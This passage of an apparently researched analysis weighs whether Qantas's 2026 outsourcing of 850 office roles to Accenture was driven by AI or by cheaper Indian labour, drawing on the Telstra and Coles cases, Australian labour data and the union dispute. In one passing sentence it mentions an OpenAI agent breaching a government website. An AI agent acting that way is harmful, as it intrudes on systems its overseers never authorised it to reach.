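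| | Qantas would have moved the jobs without AI | Qantas would not have moved the jobs without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **It would have moved them without cheaper labour** | Either reason was enough | AI was the main cause |
| **It would not have moved them without cheaper labour** | Cheaper labour was the main cause | It needed both reasons |

The unions believe that cheaper labour was the main cause. The least plausible explanation is that AI would have been enough without cheaper labour. Accenture will do some of the work in Australia and could presumably have done more there if wages had not mattered. Hudson's account is most plausible if Qantas needed both reasons. The charge of AI washing would then be weak, but an announcement that focused on AI, with little about wages, would still be one-sided.

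### How 850 roles might divide

Some of the disagreement is about timing. The Sydney clerk loses their job first, and software later replaces a worker in India. The two job losses can have different causes.

How much the clerk loses when her job moves to India depends partly on what would have happened to it otherwise. If Qantas would have automated the job in 2029 anyway, she loses two years of employment and perhaps the chance to stay on to settle disputed bills. If software would never have done the job well enough, her entire loss is due to the move.

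The table below uses invented numbers to divide the 850 roles. It assumes that all the changes happen in mid-2027, which is simpler than Qantas's plan, and that Accenture then automates the work of 150 roles each year.

| | Work done by Accenture's staff | Work done by software | Jobs kept at Qantas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 650 | 50 | 150 |
| Mid-2028 | 500 | 200 | 150 |
| Mid-2029 | 350 | 350 | 150 |
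| Mid-2030 | 200 | 500 | 150 |

In mid-2027 Qantas has cut 700 jobs, and people at Accenture are doing the work of 650 of them, so the unions' description is right for that date. By mid-2030 software does the work of 500 of those jobs, and an executive could truthfully say that AI now handles most of what the 700 employees used to do. But it would be wrong to say that AI had replaced 500 Qantas employees, because 450 of the roles it replaced were at Accenture and only 50 were at Qantas.

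Even with automation this fast, people would do most of the work for some time. If staff numbers fall once a year, Accenture's staff would do 1,500 person-years of work before mid-2030, and software would do the equivalent of 600. If Accenture automates only 30 roles a year, software would be doing the work of 140 people by the end of that period, and the unions' description would still be accurate in 2030.

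Two days after the announcement, Qantas had still not published how the work would actually be divided between software and workers in India, according to EconoTimes' *Qantas Says Accenture Deal Is Expected to Affect About 850 Roles* (2026). EconoTimes noted that WiseTech Global, an Australian maker of logistics software, had been more specific. In February, WiseTech told the stock exchange that its AI and efficiency programme could eliminate about 2,000 positions worldwide, and it named the teams where the first cuts might reach 50%. Those were forecasts too, but investors and employees can check them later.

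### How much office work AI has taken over

There is now little doubt that AI can read an invoice or answer a question about leave, but the Australian evidence so far shows only a small effect on jobs. The day before the Qantas announcement, Sarah Hunter of Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank, said there was little evidence that AI had significantly changed total employment in advanced economies. EconoTimes reported that most firms the bank had consulted said AI had not affected their headcount. The bank saw slightly weaker job advertising in some occupations exposed to AI, but thought other factors might explain it. In July a government report had found "no evidence to date of broad labour market upheaval" from generative AI, according to Information Age.

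National figures suggest that an employer replacing hundreds of office workers with software in 2026 would be unusual, and that Qantas would be relying on a change most Australian firms have not yet been through. But the figures would hardly move even if Qantas automated all 850 roles, so they can't show what will happen in one finance department.

### What happened at Telstra

The closest precedent is Telstra's joint venture with Accenture on data and AI. When Telstra announced it in January 2025, a central aim was to redesign business processes around "agentic AI", software that can carry out a task of several steps with little human direction. Accenture would own 60% of the venture and Telstra 40%, for seven years. (International Business Times gave the same seven-year term for the Qantas contract, which may be a coincidence or a confusion of the two deals.)

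Wiggins (2025), in *‘It’s like a marriage’*, put Telstra's spending at A$100 million a year, or A$700 million in all. Accenture would not say how much it was contributing, but Kim Krogh Andersen, Telstra's head of product and technology, said it would "invest heavily upfront". Telstra's plans for AI included processing invoices, but its managers, like Hudson, wanted to simplify their data first. Dayle Stevens, one of the venture's two chief executives, expected progress on this in the first one to two years.

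Telstra differed from Qantas in what it offered its staff. Almost 600 Telstra employees moved into the venture, alongside about 600 from Accenture, and Telstra promised to offer its people a job back at the end of the seven years. A client can evidently transfer both the work and the people who know it to Accenture. But these were data and AI specialists, whom Accenture had more reason to want than invoice clerks.

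In February 2026, less than a year after it started work, the venture proposed cutting about 209 positions, roughly a sixth of its initial workforce of 1,200. iTnews' *Telstra-Accenture Data and AI joint venture to cut 209 positions* quoted a spokesperson as saying that some work was "no longer needed" and some would move to the venture's team in India. When the venture launched, TelecomTV's *Telstra to form AI joint venture with Accenture* cited local reports that job losses seemed likely.

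It is unclear how many of the 209 roles went to India. Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India* reported that the venture had not confirmed a number, and that consultation might reduce the total. *Telstra, Accenture to cut 209 jobs for data and AI venture* (Croft, 2026) reported that a smaller number of offshore staff would replace only some of the roles. A later iTnews article reported that all 209 were going to India, which doesn't match the spokesperson's statement.

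The phrase "no longer needed" doesn't show whether AI was responsible either. A role can become unnecessary because software now does the work or because a project to retire an old system has finished. A source told iTnews that the venture had underperformed, including on introducing AI-enabled services. If that is true, Australian jobs were going while the AI was behind schedule, as one would expect at Qantas from Gal's argument. The venture denied the claim and said it had made "strong progress". The evidence on both sides is weak, because one source is anonymous, the other is a company spokesperson, and neither gave a measurement.

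In *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026), the Communication Workers Union accused Telstra of replacing skilled Australians with cheaper labour and wrote, "This isn't about AI taking people's jobs." The venture said it wanted Accenture's "advanced AI expertise and specialist hub in India", along with "improved cost efficiencies" over time. This is relevant to Qantas because work may go to India partly for the engineers who can automate it. But the engineers don't need the invoice clerks to be in the same country, and the Telstra venture had staff in both Australia and India.

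Telstra has been more reluctant than Qantas to connect AI with its current job cuts. On the same day that it proposed the 209 cuts, it separately proposed cutting 631 roles in its enterprise division, but denied that AI would replace any of them. It also denied that AI was behind 550 cuts in July 2025. Yet its chief executive, Vicki Brady, has told investors that AI will help make the workforce smaller by 2030. Hudson, by contrast, linked her forecast about AI to Qantas's current cuts.

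Telstra shed 2,356 roles during 2025 and attributed much of that to overhauling its enterprise division, according to Information Age's *Telstra posts $1.2b half-year profit as 1,000 jobs cut*. Reports clearly place only the 209 cuts inside the venture, so Information Age's August statement that the venture's rollout "led to the axing of thousands of positions" at Telstra seems to be wrong.

### What Telstra has gained from AI

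The clearest published gains are in customer service. Telstra (2026) wrote in its annual report that an AI assistant in its customer app had "handled" 34% of total enquiries since March. This fast progress makes Hudson's expectations more believable. But some of those enquiries may still have needed a person to resolve them, and a customer's question about a phone bill is easier to handle than a caterer's request for payment.

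The annual report credits the joint venture with strengthening Telstra's data foundations and supporting AI "at scale". Its example is software that spots payment problems when customers move to a new system, before they need to call. This is close to finance work, but the report doesn't say how much money it saved. Telstra also told investors that programmers had become 20% more productive with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that any company can buy without forming a joint venture or moving jobs.

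Telstra's accounts can't show how much the venture saved. Telstra's *FY26 results* (2026) attributed about half of the year's company-wide cost reduction to selling businesses and dropping products. Company-wide spending on redundancies also rose to about A$206 million, from the usual A$80–100 million, according to Telstra's transcript of its August briefing.

Brady said in August that Telstra had removed another 15 data platforms over the year to simplify its data, and had 17 left, with a target of three. This work was well advanced but unfinished sixteen months after the venture started. If Qantas moved at a similar pace from mid-2027, people in India would probably still be handling many of its invoices at the end of 2028.

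Workers in India might keep doing these tasks for longer if AI proves expensive to run. In iTnews' *Telstra says AI cost-benefits need close examination*, Telstra's chief financial officer, Michael Ackland, warned that payments for software, cloud computing and AI could "offset your benefits". Moving work to India makes this problem worse because software saves less when it replaces a cheaper worker. In the invented bid, the software cost Accenture about A$10,500 for each year of human work it replaced, so automation saved money. At A$50,000, it would still save money if it replaced a Sydney clerk who cost A$100,000 a year, but Accenture would lose money if it replaced someone in India who cost A$30,000. On cost alone, Qantas would therefore have had more reason to automate the clerk's job if it had kept the job in Sydney. Falling AI prices would shrink this effect, and a client may want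 software for its speed or accuracy.

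## Whether cost alone would have moved the jobs

Qantas was under pressure to save money in the months before the Accenture deal, mainly because war in the Middle East had raised jet fuel prices in the second half of the financial year that ended in June. Xinhua's *Qantas profit down almost 20 pct amid fuel price spike* (2026) reported a statutory profit after tax of A$1.29 billion. That was A$316 million less than the year before, according to Australian Aviation's *Iran war costs Qantas $420m in 2026 financial year* (2026). Underlying profit before tax, which leaves out one-off items, fell by 13.8% to A$2.06 billion.

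Hudson said the conflict had added A$610 million to the fuel bill, and that higher fares, changes to flights and other measures had limited the net cost to A$420 million. That is more than the roughly A$330 million fall in underlying profit, so without the war Qantas would probably have earned slightly more than in the previous year. Revenue also grew by 7.1%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Qantas says profits slump as fuel costs surge* (2026). Profit fell because of the price of fuel, and these results show little sign that the airline's head office had become a burden.

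### Why a profitable airline might still cut costs

A profitable company still gains from using a cheaper supplier. If Accenture can process supplier invoices for A$1 million less than Qantas spends now, pre-tax profit is A$1 million higher, in good years and bad. Qantas also has other uses for the money. Orient Aviation's *Qantas records $1.48 billion underlying annual profit* (2026) quoted Hudson on "the largest fleet renewal in our history" and reported that the group was discussing about 20 more firm aircraft orders from 2030. The profits that union officials and Greens politicians cite show that Qantas could afford to keep the jobs. That matters for whether the cuts are fair, but it is weak evidence of why the company made them.

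The wage gap alone doesn't explain why Qantas signed in 2026 rather than 2016, because the gap is decades old. Something else must have changed, and fuel costs are an obvious candidate. Four days before announcing the job cuts, Qantas said it would keep adjusting fares and flights in response to fuel costs, Xinhua reported.

But the Accenture deal is a slow way to pay for fuel. The first changes are due by mid-2027, and Qantas will have to make redundancy payments before it saves much. In August the airline forecast high fuel prices for the second half of 2026, and Accenture will have taken over few of the jobs, if any, by the end of that year. Raising fares works much faster. Fuel may still have mattered indirectly, by making the board stricter about every other expense.

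AI had also changed by 2026, so it could explain the timing too, and the two explanations can support each other. An airline that must pay for new aircraft and expensive fuel has less to spend on old office software, so Accenture's promise to invest upfront in data platforms would be especially welcome. In that case, Accenture's plans for AI would have been part of its appeal to Qantas because the budget was tight.

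Hudson gave one reason unrelated to wages. She said of data and AI skills, "we cannot hire at the pace this work needs", according to Novaknown. But a shortage of engineers does not explain replacing the procurement staff, whom Qantas had already hired.

### How large the saving could be

Nobody outside the deal can reliably estimate the yearly saving while Qantas keeps the contract's value and its own forecast private. The gap between salaries in Sydney and India overstates the saving, possibly by a lot. Qantas will stop paying wages, superannuation (compulsory pension contributions) and office costs for the roles it cuts, but it will start paying Accenture a fee that has to cover Accenture's staff in both countries, its upfront investment and its profit. Qantas will also need its own managers to check the work.

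This table illustrates how much the saving would matter at different sizes. It uses invented savings per role and leaves out one-off costs such as redundancy payments.

| Yearly saving per role | Total for 850 roles | Share of underlying pre-tax profit in 2025–26 | Share of the A$420 million net fuel cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$30,000 | A$25.5 million | 1.2% | 6% |
| A$60,000 | A$51 million | 2.5% | 12% |
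| A$100,000 | A$85 million | 4.1% | 20% |

The last row assumes a generous saving. For a clerk who costs A$100,000 a year to employ, it would mean Accenture did the work for free. To recover the whole A$420 million, Qantas would have to save about A$494,000 on each role. So the deal cannot have been a remedy for the fuel shock, though saving a few tens of millions of dollars a year is an ordinary reason to sign an outsourcing contract.

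Qantas shares rose 6.34% to A$9.90 on the day of the announcement, but Novaknown noted that cheaper oil had also helped. A rough calculation suggests that oil, or something else besides the 850 jobs, caused much of the rise. If investors value a dollar saved on office staff as highly as any other dollar of profit, the deal would have to add 6.34% to yearly pre-tax profit to justify the whole rise. That is about A$131 million on last year's figure, or A$154,000 for each role, which is probably more than Qantas spends on many of these employees. Investors may also have taken the deal as a sign of further cuts to come, which would justify a larger rise.

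The share price doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Shareholders gain from both cheaper clerks and successful automation, so they would have welcomed the news either way.

### Employers that gave cost as the reason

Coles is the best evidence that a large Australian company will send this kind of work to Accenture to save money. Its August deal moved "several hundreds" of roles, mostly to India. According to Novaknown, Coles announced the deal without mentioning AI and explained, "Maintaining our cost leadership is critical."

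Like Coles, other Australian companies have cut staff at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam. Jose and Chen reported that these firms did not explicitly mention AI in their announcements, so AI evidently isn't needed to explain offshoring. Hudson herself said that Accenture had done the same work for "other airlines", and Novaknown concluded from this that Qantas had bought a standard outsourcing product.

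These cases make it quite likely that Qantas would eventually have moved some of the 850 jobs even if nobody had expected anything of AI. They are much weaker evidence of how many jobs it would have moved, or when, because a supermarket's margins and office systems differ from an airline's, and one company's decision is a small sample.

Coles didn't mention automation in its announcement, but it may still expect it from Accenture. It had its own reason to emphasize cost, because supermarkets compete on price and their customers and investors like to hear that they keep expenses down. Coles may have had two true reasons and given the more attractive one, just as the unions suspect Qantas of choosing AI as the more attractive explanation.

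WiseTech and Atlassian, an Australian company that makes software for managing office projects, have attributed job cuts this year to AI. Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs worldwide in March. Their explanations are easier to believe partly because both companies employ many programmers, and coding is among the tasks AI does best. Reuters also did not report that either had handed the work to a contractor abroad, which makes cheaper foreign labour a less obvious alternative explanation. But software companies can also cut jobs for other reasons, such as slower sales or too much hiring in earlier years. Their statements do not prove that AI was the main cause of their own cuts, or that it explains cuts in an airline's finance department.

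Coles and Qantas signed with Accenture within three months of each other, which suggests a common cause. That cause could have been AI, which reached both companies at about the same time, or the economy, which was squeezing both. The Reserve Bank had raised interest rates five times in 2026, to their highest level in 18 years, and unemployment had reached a five-year high of 4.7%. Companies often look for savings in such conditions, so the timing fits the unions' explanation as well as Hudson's.

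### The incentive to name AI

Uri Gal told Reuters that "there are real incentives to engage in AI washing", because an AI transformation makes a company look better than ordinary cost-cutting does. He thought the Qantas decision showed how companies can use AI to help justify a restructuring before the technology has made anyone more productive.

Some of the early coverage bore him out. The *Australian Financial Review*'s Chanticleer column, which many investors read, ran the headline "Qantas just showed you how AI will kill white-collar jobs". According to Novaknown's summary, the column described companies that offshore jobs first and automate them later. Prime Minister Albanese was presenting his response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website when journalists asked him about the 850 Qantas jobs, which were moving mostly to India. He answered by calling AI "an enormous opportunity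 and a major economic issue", though AI was already the subject.

The incentive to cite AI is weaker than it first looks, because doing so also invites criticism. Within two days, a union and a senator had accused Qantas of dishonesty over its explanation. A plain offshoring announcement would also have angered the ASU, as it did at Coles, but nobody could have called it AI washing. The AI explanation probably appeals most to investors and other executives.

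A motive to mislead also does not show that anyone misled. Nearly every company that cuts jobs has some reason to present the decision favourably, including companies that really are cutting them because of AI. The incentive does affect how much we can learn from the announcement, and some invented probabilities make this clearer.

Suppose that before hearing Qantas's explanation, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI was the main reason for the cuts. If it was, Qantas would almost certainly mention AI, say with a probability of 95%. The observer's revised estimate then depends on how often a company would cite AI when the main reason was something else.

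- If only 10% of such companies would do so, the explanation is good evidence. The odds that AI was the main reason rise from 3 to 7 up to about 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.
- If 60% would do so, the explanation tells the observer little, and the probability rises only from 30% to 40%.

A stronger incentive makes the second case more realistic, so Gal was right to advise caution. But even in that case the probability rises slightly. The incentive is a reason to discount Hudson's explanation, not to treat it as evidence of the opposite.

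The Coles example helps Qantas. Coles and the companies that Reuters described had the same incentive to blame AI for offshoring office work but did not, which suggests that companies can resist it. If every company that offshored such work blamed AI, Hudson's explanation would be worthless as evidence. The unions can cite Coles to show that cost is enough to move jobs, but the example also shows that a company moving jobs for cost may say so.

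### What national figures can add

The plausibility of Qantas's explanation also depends on how often AI reduces office employment in Australia. If it very rarely does, an observer should start by considering the explanation unlikely and want better evidence from Hudson.

Sarah Hunter, the Reserve Bank's assistant governor for economics, said in a speech on 9 November that there was only limited evidence that AI had raised productivity across the economy, and she compared AI to electricity, whose largest gains took decades to arrive (Robson, *How to use the RBA's predictions to get ahead of the curve*). Most of the businesses that the bank's staff regularly interview through its liaison programme had seen no effect on their headcount, and MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) quoted her as saying that they did not expect one over the next year either. But she saw signs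 of weaker hiring abroad, especially of young people in the occupations that AI could affect most.

AAP's *The roles expected to be in hot demand from AI boom* reported that just over half of the firms in a Reserve Bank survey of more than 100 expected greater use of AI to reduce headcount within three years. Their answers did not count jobs that faster growth might create. This expectation is fairly close to Qantas's own account, since Hudson spoke of automation "over time" and not of software that was ready to take over. Unlike most firms in the liaison programme, Qantas is acting on that expectation now.

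The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026) gave the first results of new questions about AI in its quarterly survey of businesses. About 82% of businesses said AI had no effect on their number of vacancies, 4% said it had reduced them, and fewer than 1% said it had increased them. In information media and telecommunications, 16% reported a reduction. About 8% of all businesses expected fewer vacancies because of AI over the next 12 months.

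These answers are more direct than most labour statistics because employers gave the cause themselves, but employers may also have flattered themselves in the way Gal described. The question covered vacancies, not existing jobs, so a company could cut 850 positions without affecting the results. The percentages also count businesses, not workers. Small firms greatly outnumber large companies with big finance departments, where the rate might be quite different.

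The government's most detailed study is *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). It took scores for how far generative AI could automate each of 355 occupations and compared them with employment figures from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A language model had produced the scores by judging the tasks in each occupation.

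Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% between then and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The comparison is relevant to Qantas because accountants, accounting clerks, purchasing clerks and marketing professionals are in the most exposed fifth. Human resources clerks have the fourth-highest exposure score of any occupation.

The raw gap may be misleading because clerical work's share of employment was already falling before ChatGPT. DEWR therefore used a statistical model to estimate how far employment in each occupation had departed from its earlier trend. In an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average (well above average but not extreme), employment was about 2% below that trend. Even this small effect is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant (chance could easily explain it) when DEWR used either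 of two other measures of exposure or left the COVID period out of the earlier data.

DEWR's figures end in February, when unemployment was 4.2%, and the rate has since risen by half a percentage point. AI has also improved, so the effect may be larger now. But a 2% shortfall in a department of 1,000 people would be 20 jobs, which an employer could usually manage by not replacing people who leave. Qantas plans much deeper cuts. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026), a Reserve Bank staff note, observed that studies abroad had tended to find fewer jobs for young people entering occupations exposed to AI, rather than more layoffs. Qantas's plan to remove hundreds of experienced staff at once does not fit that pattern.

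The national evidence therefore justifies some initial doubt about any company that blames AI for large job cuts, but not much more, because averages conceal large differences between employers. Programmers are in DEWR's most exposed group, yet their employment grew by 25% over the period. Atlassian and WiseTech could still have been right about their own programmers, because other companies could have been hiring while they were cutting. Similarly, AI could have transformed the finance department at Mascot while leaving most others unaffected.

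The scores also measure what AI could do, not what any employer has done with it. Major made this point about exposure measures generally, and DEWR acknowledged that its model does not measure whether firms adopted AI. Accountants get the same exposure score whether their finance department still works entirely by hand or has automated most of its invoicing.

The office jobs that AI can most easily automate are often also the easiest to send abroad, because people do them on a computer, with written records and fixed procedures. When an Australian employer moves its invoice work to India, employment in an exposed occupation falls in Australia, just as it would if software had taken over. DEWR warned that other changes affecting the same occupations could contribute to its estimate, and offshoring is a plausible one. Unless the affected staff find similar work elsewhere, Qantas's cuts will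 count as weaker employment in AI-exposed occupations, whether software or workers in India take over the work.

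## Whether Qantas's earlier statements fit its explanation

Qantas spoke about AI and office work several times before it had to explain the 850 job cuts. Those statements help test its explanation because the airline had less reason to tailor them to the cuts. They are also relevant to the ASU's complaint that Qantas said in August it had no plan to send jobs abroad.

The oldest evidence supports Hudson's explanation. With its annual results in 2025, Qantas outlined a "group-wide AI capability", according to iTnews' *Qantas is building a group-wide AI capability*. It had already given senior corporate teams an AI assistant, and it planned further uses in corporate support and in procurement, one of the four departments it named in November 2026. In December 2025 it appointed a chief technology, AI and transformation officer and said it was also looking for a chief AI officer, Croft reported.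 So Hudson did not invent an interest in office AI to justify the Accenture deal. But giving senior staff an AI assistant is a much smaller step than handing whole office functions to a contractor.

### February: 30 jobs at head office

In mid-February, Qantas told staff in 30 head-office roles that their jobs would be cut. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Qantas and Union at Loggerheads Over Job Security in AI Era* (2026) first reported the dispute that followed, and its sister paper The Age listed freight, crew support, finance and airport services among the affected areas. Angus McFarland said managers had taken ASU members aside and "told [them] effectively that their job had been replaced by AI". They had four weeks to find another job.

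Qantas denied that AI was the reason, though it did not dispute that other technology had played a role. When journalists asked, the union would not say which AI tools it meant.

McFarland's word "effectively" suggests that he was summarising. A manager may have said something vaguer, for example that new systems had changed the work. Or managers may have blamed AI and head office later disowned the explanation. The published reports don't show which happened, but the union made the claim without giving supporting details.

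When the ASU asked whether more cuts would follow, Qantas said no further jobs should go as part of the restructure it had announced in December. The Accenture deal looks like a separate programme, so that answer may well have been accurate, but it did not indicate what would happen to head office nine months later.

Hudson gave a better hint on 26 February, when Qantas published its half-year results. She promised that the airline would be "a net employer of Australians" up to 2030 but, according to Capital Brief, added that "the mix of those employees might change as technology rolls out". More than half of the 8,500 jobs she promised were for cabin crew and pilots, according to the airline blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026). Qantas could cut 850 office jobs and still keep that promise.

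### May: Hudson's remarks to investors

In early May, Hudson discussed AI at the Macquarie Australia Conference, an investor event. People Matters' *Qantas in talks with Accenture as reports flag 1,000 offshore back office* quotes most fully her best-known remark from this period. She said she put no limits on how Qantas thought about AI, and that it was not right "to only think about the value" as coming "through headcount reduction".

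By saying "only", Hudson objected to a narrow view of AI but also accepted that a smaller workforce was part of its value. Scott Cowen read her comments that way in his letter to her. Nelson reported that, in a separate statement, Cowen asked for an urgent meeting and said that AI should support staff and not become "a high-tech smokescreen for further job slashing".

Cowen also said Qantas had "already removed 400 head office roles this year". The February reports put the figure at 30, and Nelson's article doesn't explain the difference. Cowen may have been counting vacancies Qantas left unfilled, or other cuts the press missed, or he may have been wrong. If he was right, head office was shrinking quickly well before the Accenture deal, but the smaller figure is safer to use.

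Hudson's main example at the conference is a little hard to reconcile with her later case for outsourcing. She described a team of three that had spent four weeks building an AI tool to predict each day's punctuality from flight schedules, maintenance records, staff rosters, weather patterns and passengers' connections. Hudson said on-time performance had since improved by three to four points, although other things also affect whether flights leave on time.

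In November she told staff that Qantas's old systems were not designed to work together and that it could not hire data and AI specialists fast enough. Yet three people had apparently combined five kinds of records in a month. The ASU could reasonably ask why a few more teams like that could not have worked on the finance department.

Qantas could fairly reply that a forecast of delays is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, while a payment to a caterer has to be right, and that reading data from five systems is easier than replacing them. The example shows that Qantas could do some useful AI work without moving jobs, which gives some support to the union's argument that it could have invested locally, but it doesn't show that a small team could have rebuilt four departments.

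### August: Project iQ and the disputed assurance

At the start of August the *Australian Financial Review* reported that Qantas was in "advanced discussions" with Accenture about Project iQ, which could send up to 1,000 marketing, finance, human resources and other back-office roles to India. Qantas confirmed the talks but called them "early-stage". Its spokesperson said the airline was looking for ways to speed up its use of technology and AI and had made no decisions.

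The August statement didn't mention offshoring or say whether any office jobs were at risk. It did mention the thousands of pilots, cabin crew and engineers that Qantas had hired or would hire, and the "more than 400 roles" at the new Adelaide centre. Qantas had planned to fill those roles over several years, so a reader could easily have overestimated how many jobs would be ready when the centre opened in September.

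The promise that the ASU now accuses Qantas of breaking comes from the union's account of what the airline told it and does not appear in this statement. The wording of the promise varies.

| When | Whose account | What Qantas said, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| August | Qantas's spokesperson | "no formal agreement is in place and no decisions have been made" |
| August | Cowen | "there is no plan to offshore any Australian jobs" |
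| August | Information Age, summarising the ASU | It had no plans to cut or offshore Australian jobs under any agreement |
| August | Information Age, summarising Qantas | Job losses were not "on the cards" |
| November | Cowen | It "told us directly there was no plan to offshore any jobs" |
| November | Australian Aviation, summarising the ASU | It had assured employees that it had no plan to offshore Australian jobs |

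Only the first row quotes Qantas directly, and the quoted words don't rule anything out. Information Age's summary of the airline's position goes further than the statement it quoted. The spokesperson may have said more than the magazine printed, but it seems more likely that the magazine paraphrased loosely.

The other accounts all come from the union. They differ on whether the assurance covered only offshoring or job cuts too, and on whether Qantas gave it to the union or to employees. These differences are small, and Qantas could have told both groups. But none of these reports quotes a letter, an email or minutes of a meeting, or names the person who gave the assurance. If the ASU has a written record, publishing it would settle most of the argument about wording.

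Qantas does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the union's account, even though several outlets printed Cowen's claim alongside the airline's own statements in August and again in November. A false claim would have been easy to deny, so Qantas's silence makes it somewhat more likely that somebody there did say something close to "no plan", though an airline about to consult the union might also want to avoid a quarrel over wording.

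Even if Cowen quoted Qantas exactly, "no plan" is weaker than a promise, because it describes the company's current intentions and doesn't stop it from changing them. Cowen immediately treated the statement as a promise, demanding that the airline "stay true to these commitments". But the ASU also called on Qantas to rule out offshoring, and The Nightly's *Hundreds of Qantas jobs bound for India as outsourcing talks begin* reported that the union wanted a commitment to no job losses. The union would have had little need to ask for these commitments if it thought it already had them.

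### How "no plan" could have been true

Qantas may have used "plan" narrowly, to mean something that its management or board had approved. In that sense, a company that is still considering job cuts can truthfully say it has no plan to make them, though its workers would still feel misled if it announced cuts three months later. A company also has a legal reason to be careful about saying it has decided anything, because a decision can trigger its duty to consult.

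The person who spoke to the union may also have known little about the talks. Companies usually keep such negotiations to a small group, and a manager who deals with unions might have passed on an assurance in good faith.

The *Financial Review*'s report makes it hard to believe the more generous explanation, that Qantas was discussing only technology with Accenture in August and the idea of moving jobs came later. The report named the contractor, the country and three of the four departments that Qantas confirmed in November, and its figure of up to 1,000 roles was not far from 850. Somebody had evidently worked out a fairly detailed proposal by then, and Cowen said it was "not in dispute" that Qantas was considering one.

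Only 14 weeks passed between the August statement and the November announcement. In that time Qantas had to decide which work would go, agree on multi-year terms, divide the work between India and Australia, and set a timetable for the first changes. That would be very fast for a deal starting from nothing. This pace is much more plausible if Accenture had already drafted most of the deal by August, so "advanced" probably described the talks better than "early-stage".

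The only change by November may have been that Qantas agreed to the deal. An outside event is a less likely explanation. The expected fuel bill for the second half of 2026 rose from about A$3.6 billion in August to A$3.8 billion by November, according to The New Daily, but the deal was too slow to help with that. AI also kept improving over those weeks, but in November Hudson did not point to any particular advance since August.

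Qantas could answer the ASU's question about what had changed by saying that it was considering a proposal in August and later accepted it. That would be an ordinary account of a business decision, but Qantas would also be conceding that staff had been right to worry in August, when its public statement did not tell them how far the proposal had gone.

Sainsbury (2026) pointed out in *Welcome aboard! Qantas invokes the Spirit of Bangalore* that the announcement came four days after the company's annual general meeting in Canberra on 6 November. The deal must have been nearly complete by then, so shareholders met without knowing the terms Qantas published the following Tuesday. There is no evidence that the board chose the date to keep the terms from shareholders.

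### Whether the two sides exchanged positions

Qantas and the union were talking about different jobs and making different claims in February and November, although each appears to have adopted the other's argument about AI.

In February, Qantas denied that AI had replaced the people in 30 roles. In November, it explained the job cuts as part of a redesign of office work that would bring in more automation later. It did not say in either month that software was already doing its employees' jobs. Both explanations can be true, because a company can remove a finance manager in February to simplify its hierarchy and an invoice clerk in 2027 to prepare for automation.

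The airline's emphasis changed in a way that was convenient for it. In February, admitting a role for AI would have strengthened the union's demand for protection against it, which McFarland said Qantas had refused in recent bargaining over pay and conditions. In November, the obvious alternative to talking about AI was to talk about India. The change is a reason for suspicion, but Qantas would also have made both statements if they were true.

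The ASU's evidence also changed. In February it relied on members' accounts of what their managers had told them. By November Qantas itself had announced that people at Accenture would take over the work.

The complaint about offshoring was not new either. *‘Greedy’ Qantas slammed for bumper profits amid layoffs* (Nelson, 2026) reports that on 26 February Cowen accused Qantas of a "documented history of outsourcing and offshoring Australian jobs", citing its decision the year before to outsource freight operations at Western Sydney Airport. He also warned in the same statement against replacing head-office staff with "automation or AI" without rigorous testing. So the union was already worried about both offshoring and automation in February, and by May, three months before the press reported Project iQ, it was using the word "smokescreen".

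In February, though, the ASU accepted on thin evidence that AI was the cause, and in November it rejected AI as the cause when Qantas offered that explanation. Both times it chose the version less flattering to the company. If managers did blame AI for the 30 cuts, the union might have asked even then whether they were using it as an excuse. Cowen's letter in May is even harder to reconcile with the union's later position, because he described AI at Qantas as "an active program of major workforce change", a line Hudson could quote in her defence.

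### Trust and cause

Office workers have good reason to trust Qantas less after this year. The airline told them in February that one restructure would bring no further cuts, and in August that it had made no decisions about Accenture. Even if both statements were true, they would not have helped a clerk at Mascot decide whether to look for another job or take on a bigger mortgage. Staff will now read phrases such as "redeployment where possible" with caution, especially because Qantas illegally dismissed its ground handlers in 2020.

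Qantas's guardedness in August is very weak evidence of why it wanted the deal. Publicity can weaken a company's bargaining position with a contractor and prompt good employees to leave early, so Qantas would have been just as evasive about a plan to automate its invoices as about a plan to have them processed more cheaply.

Qantas's results announcement of 27 August is better evidence of motive, because Hudson was explaining the company's priorities to investors rather than responding to a leak. Qantas (2026) quoted her as saying that "cost pressures" would continue and that "transformation", the company's name for its efficiency programme, would help manage them, "including through the increased use of technology and AI". To offset inflation, Qantas aimed for about A$475 million in cost savings and extra revenue in the year to June 2027. The Accenture deal can contribute little to that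 total, since the first changes are due only around the end of that year.

Eleven weeks before the job cuts, Hudson was presenting AI to investors partly as a way to control costs. In November she mentioned efficiency but put much more weight on the speed of technological change. The August passage makes it hard to believe that cost was a minor consideration. It can't show whether Qantas would have signed without AI, because cheaper labour in India would also have helped control costs.

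## What consultation and employment law can bring to light

Qantas could lawfully make the invoice clerk redundant whether software or Accenture's staff in India took over her work. Australian employment law has no rule against AI washing, but it does regulate how an employer carries out job cuts and prohibits a few motives for them. Some of these rules could bring out facts about the Accenture deal, though probably fewer than the unions would like.

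### When a redundancy is genuine

An employee who loses her job can usually ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to rule that the dismissal was unfair. Her claim fails if the dismissal was a "genuine redundancy". Section 389 of the Fair Work Act 2009 sets three conditions for that:

1. Because of changes in the business's operational requirements, the employer no longer needs anyone to do her job.
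2. The employer has met any duty to consult about the redundancy under her enterprise agreement or award (an award sets minimum conditions for an industry or occupation).
3. It would not have been reasonable to redeploy her within the employer's business or an associated company's, which for Qantas includes Jetstar.

The Commission applies the word "anyone" in the first condition to the employer's own business, so Qantas can meet this condition even though someone at Accenture will be checking the caterer's bills. If Qantas replaced the clerk with a cheaper one, it would still need an employee in that job, and the redundancy would not be genuine. If it pays Accenture to process the invoices, the work still has to be done, but Qantas no longer needs an employee to do it.

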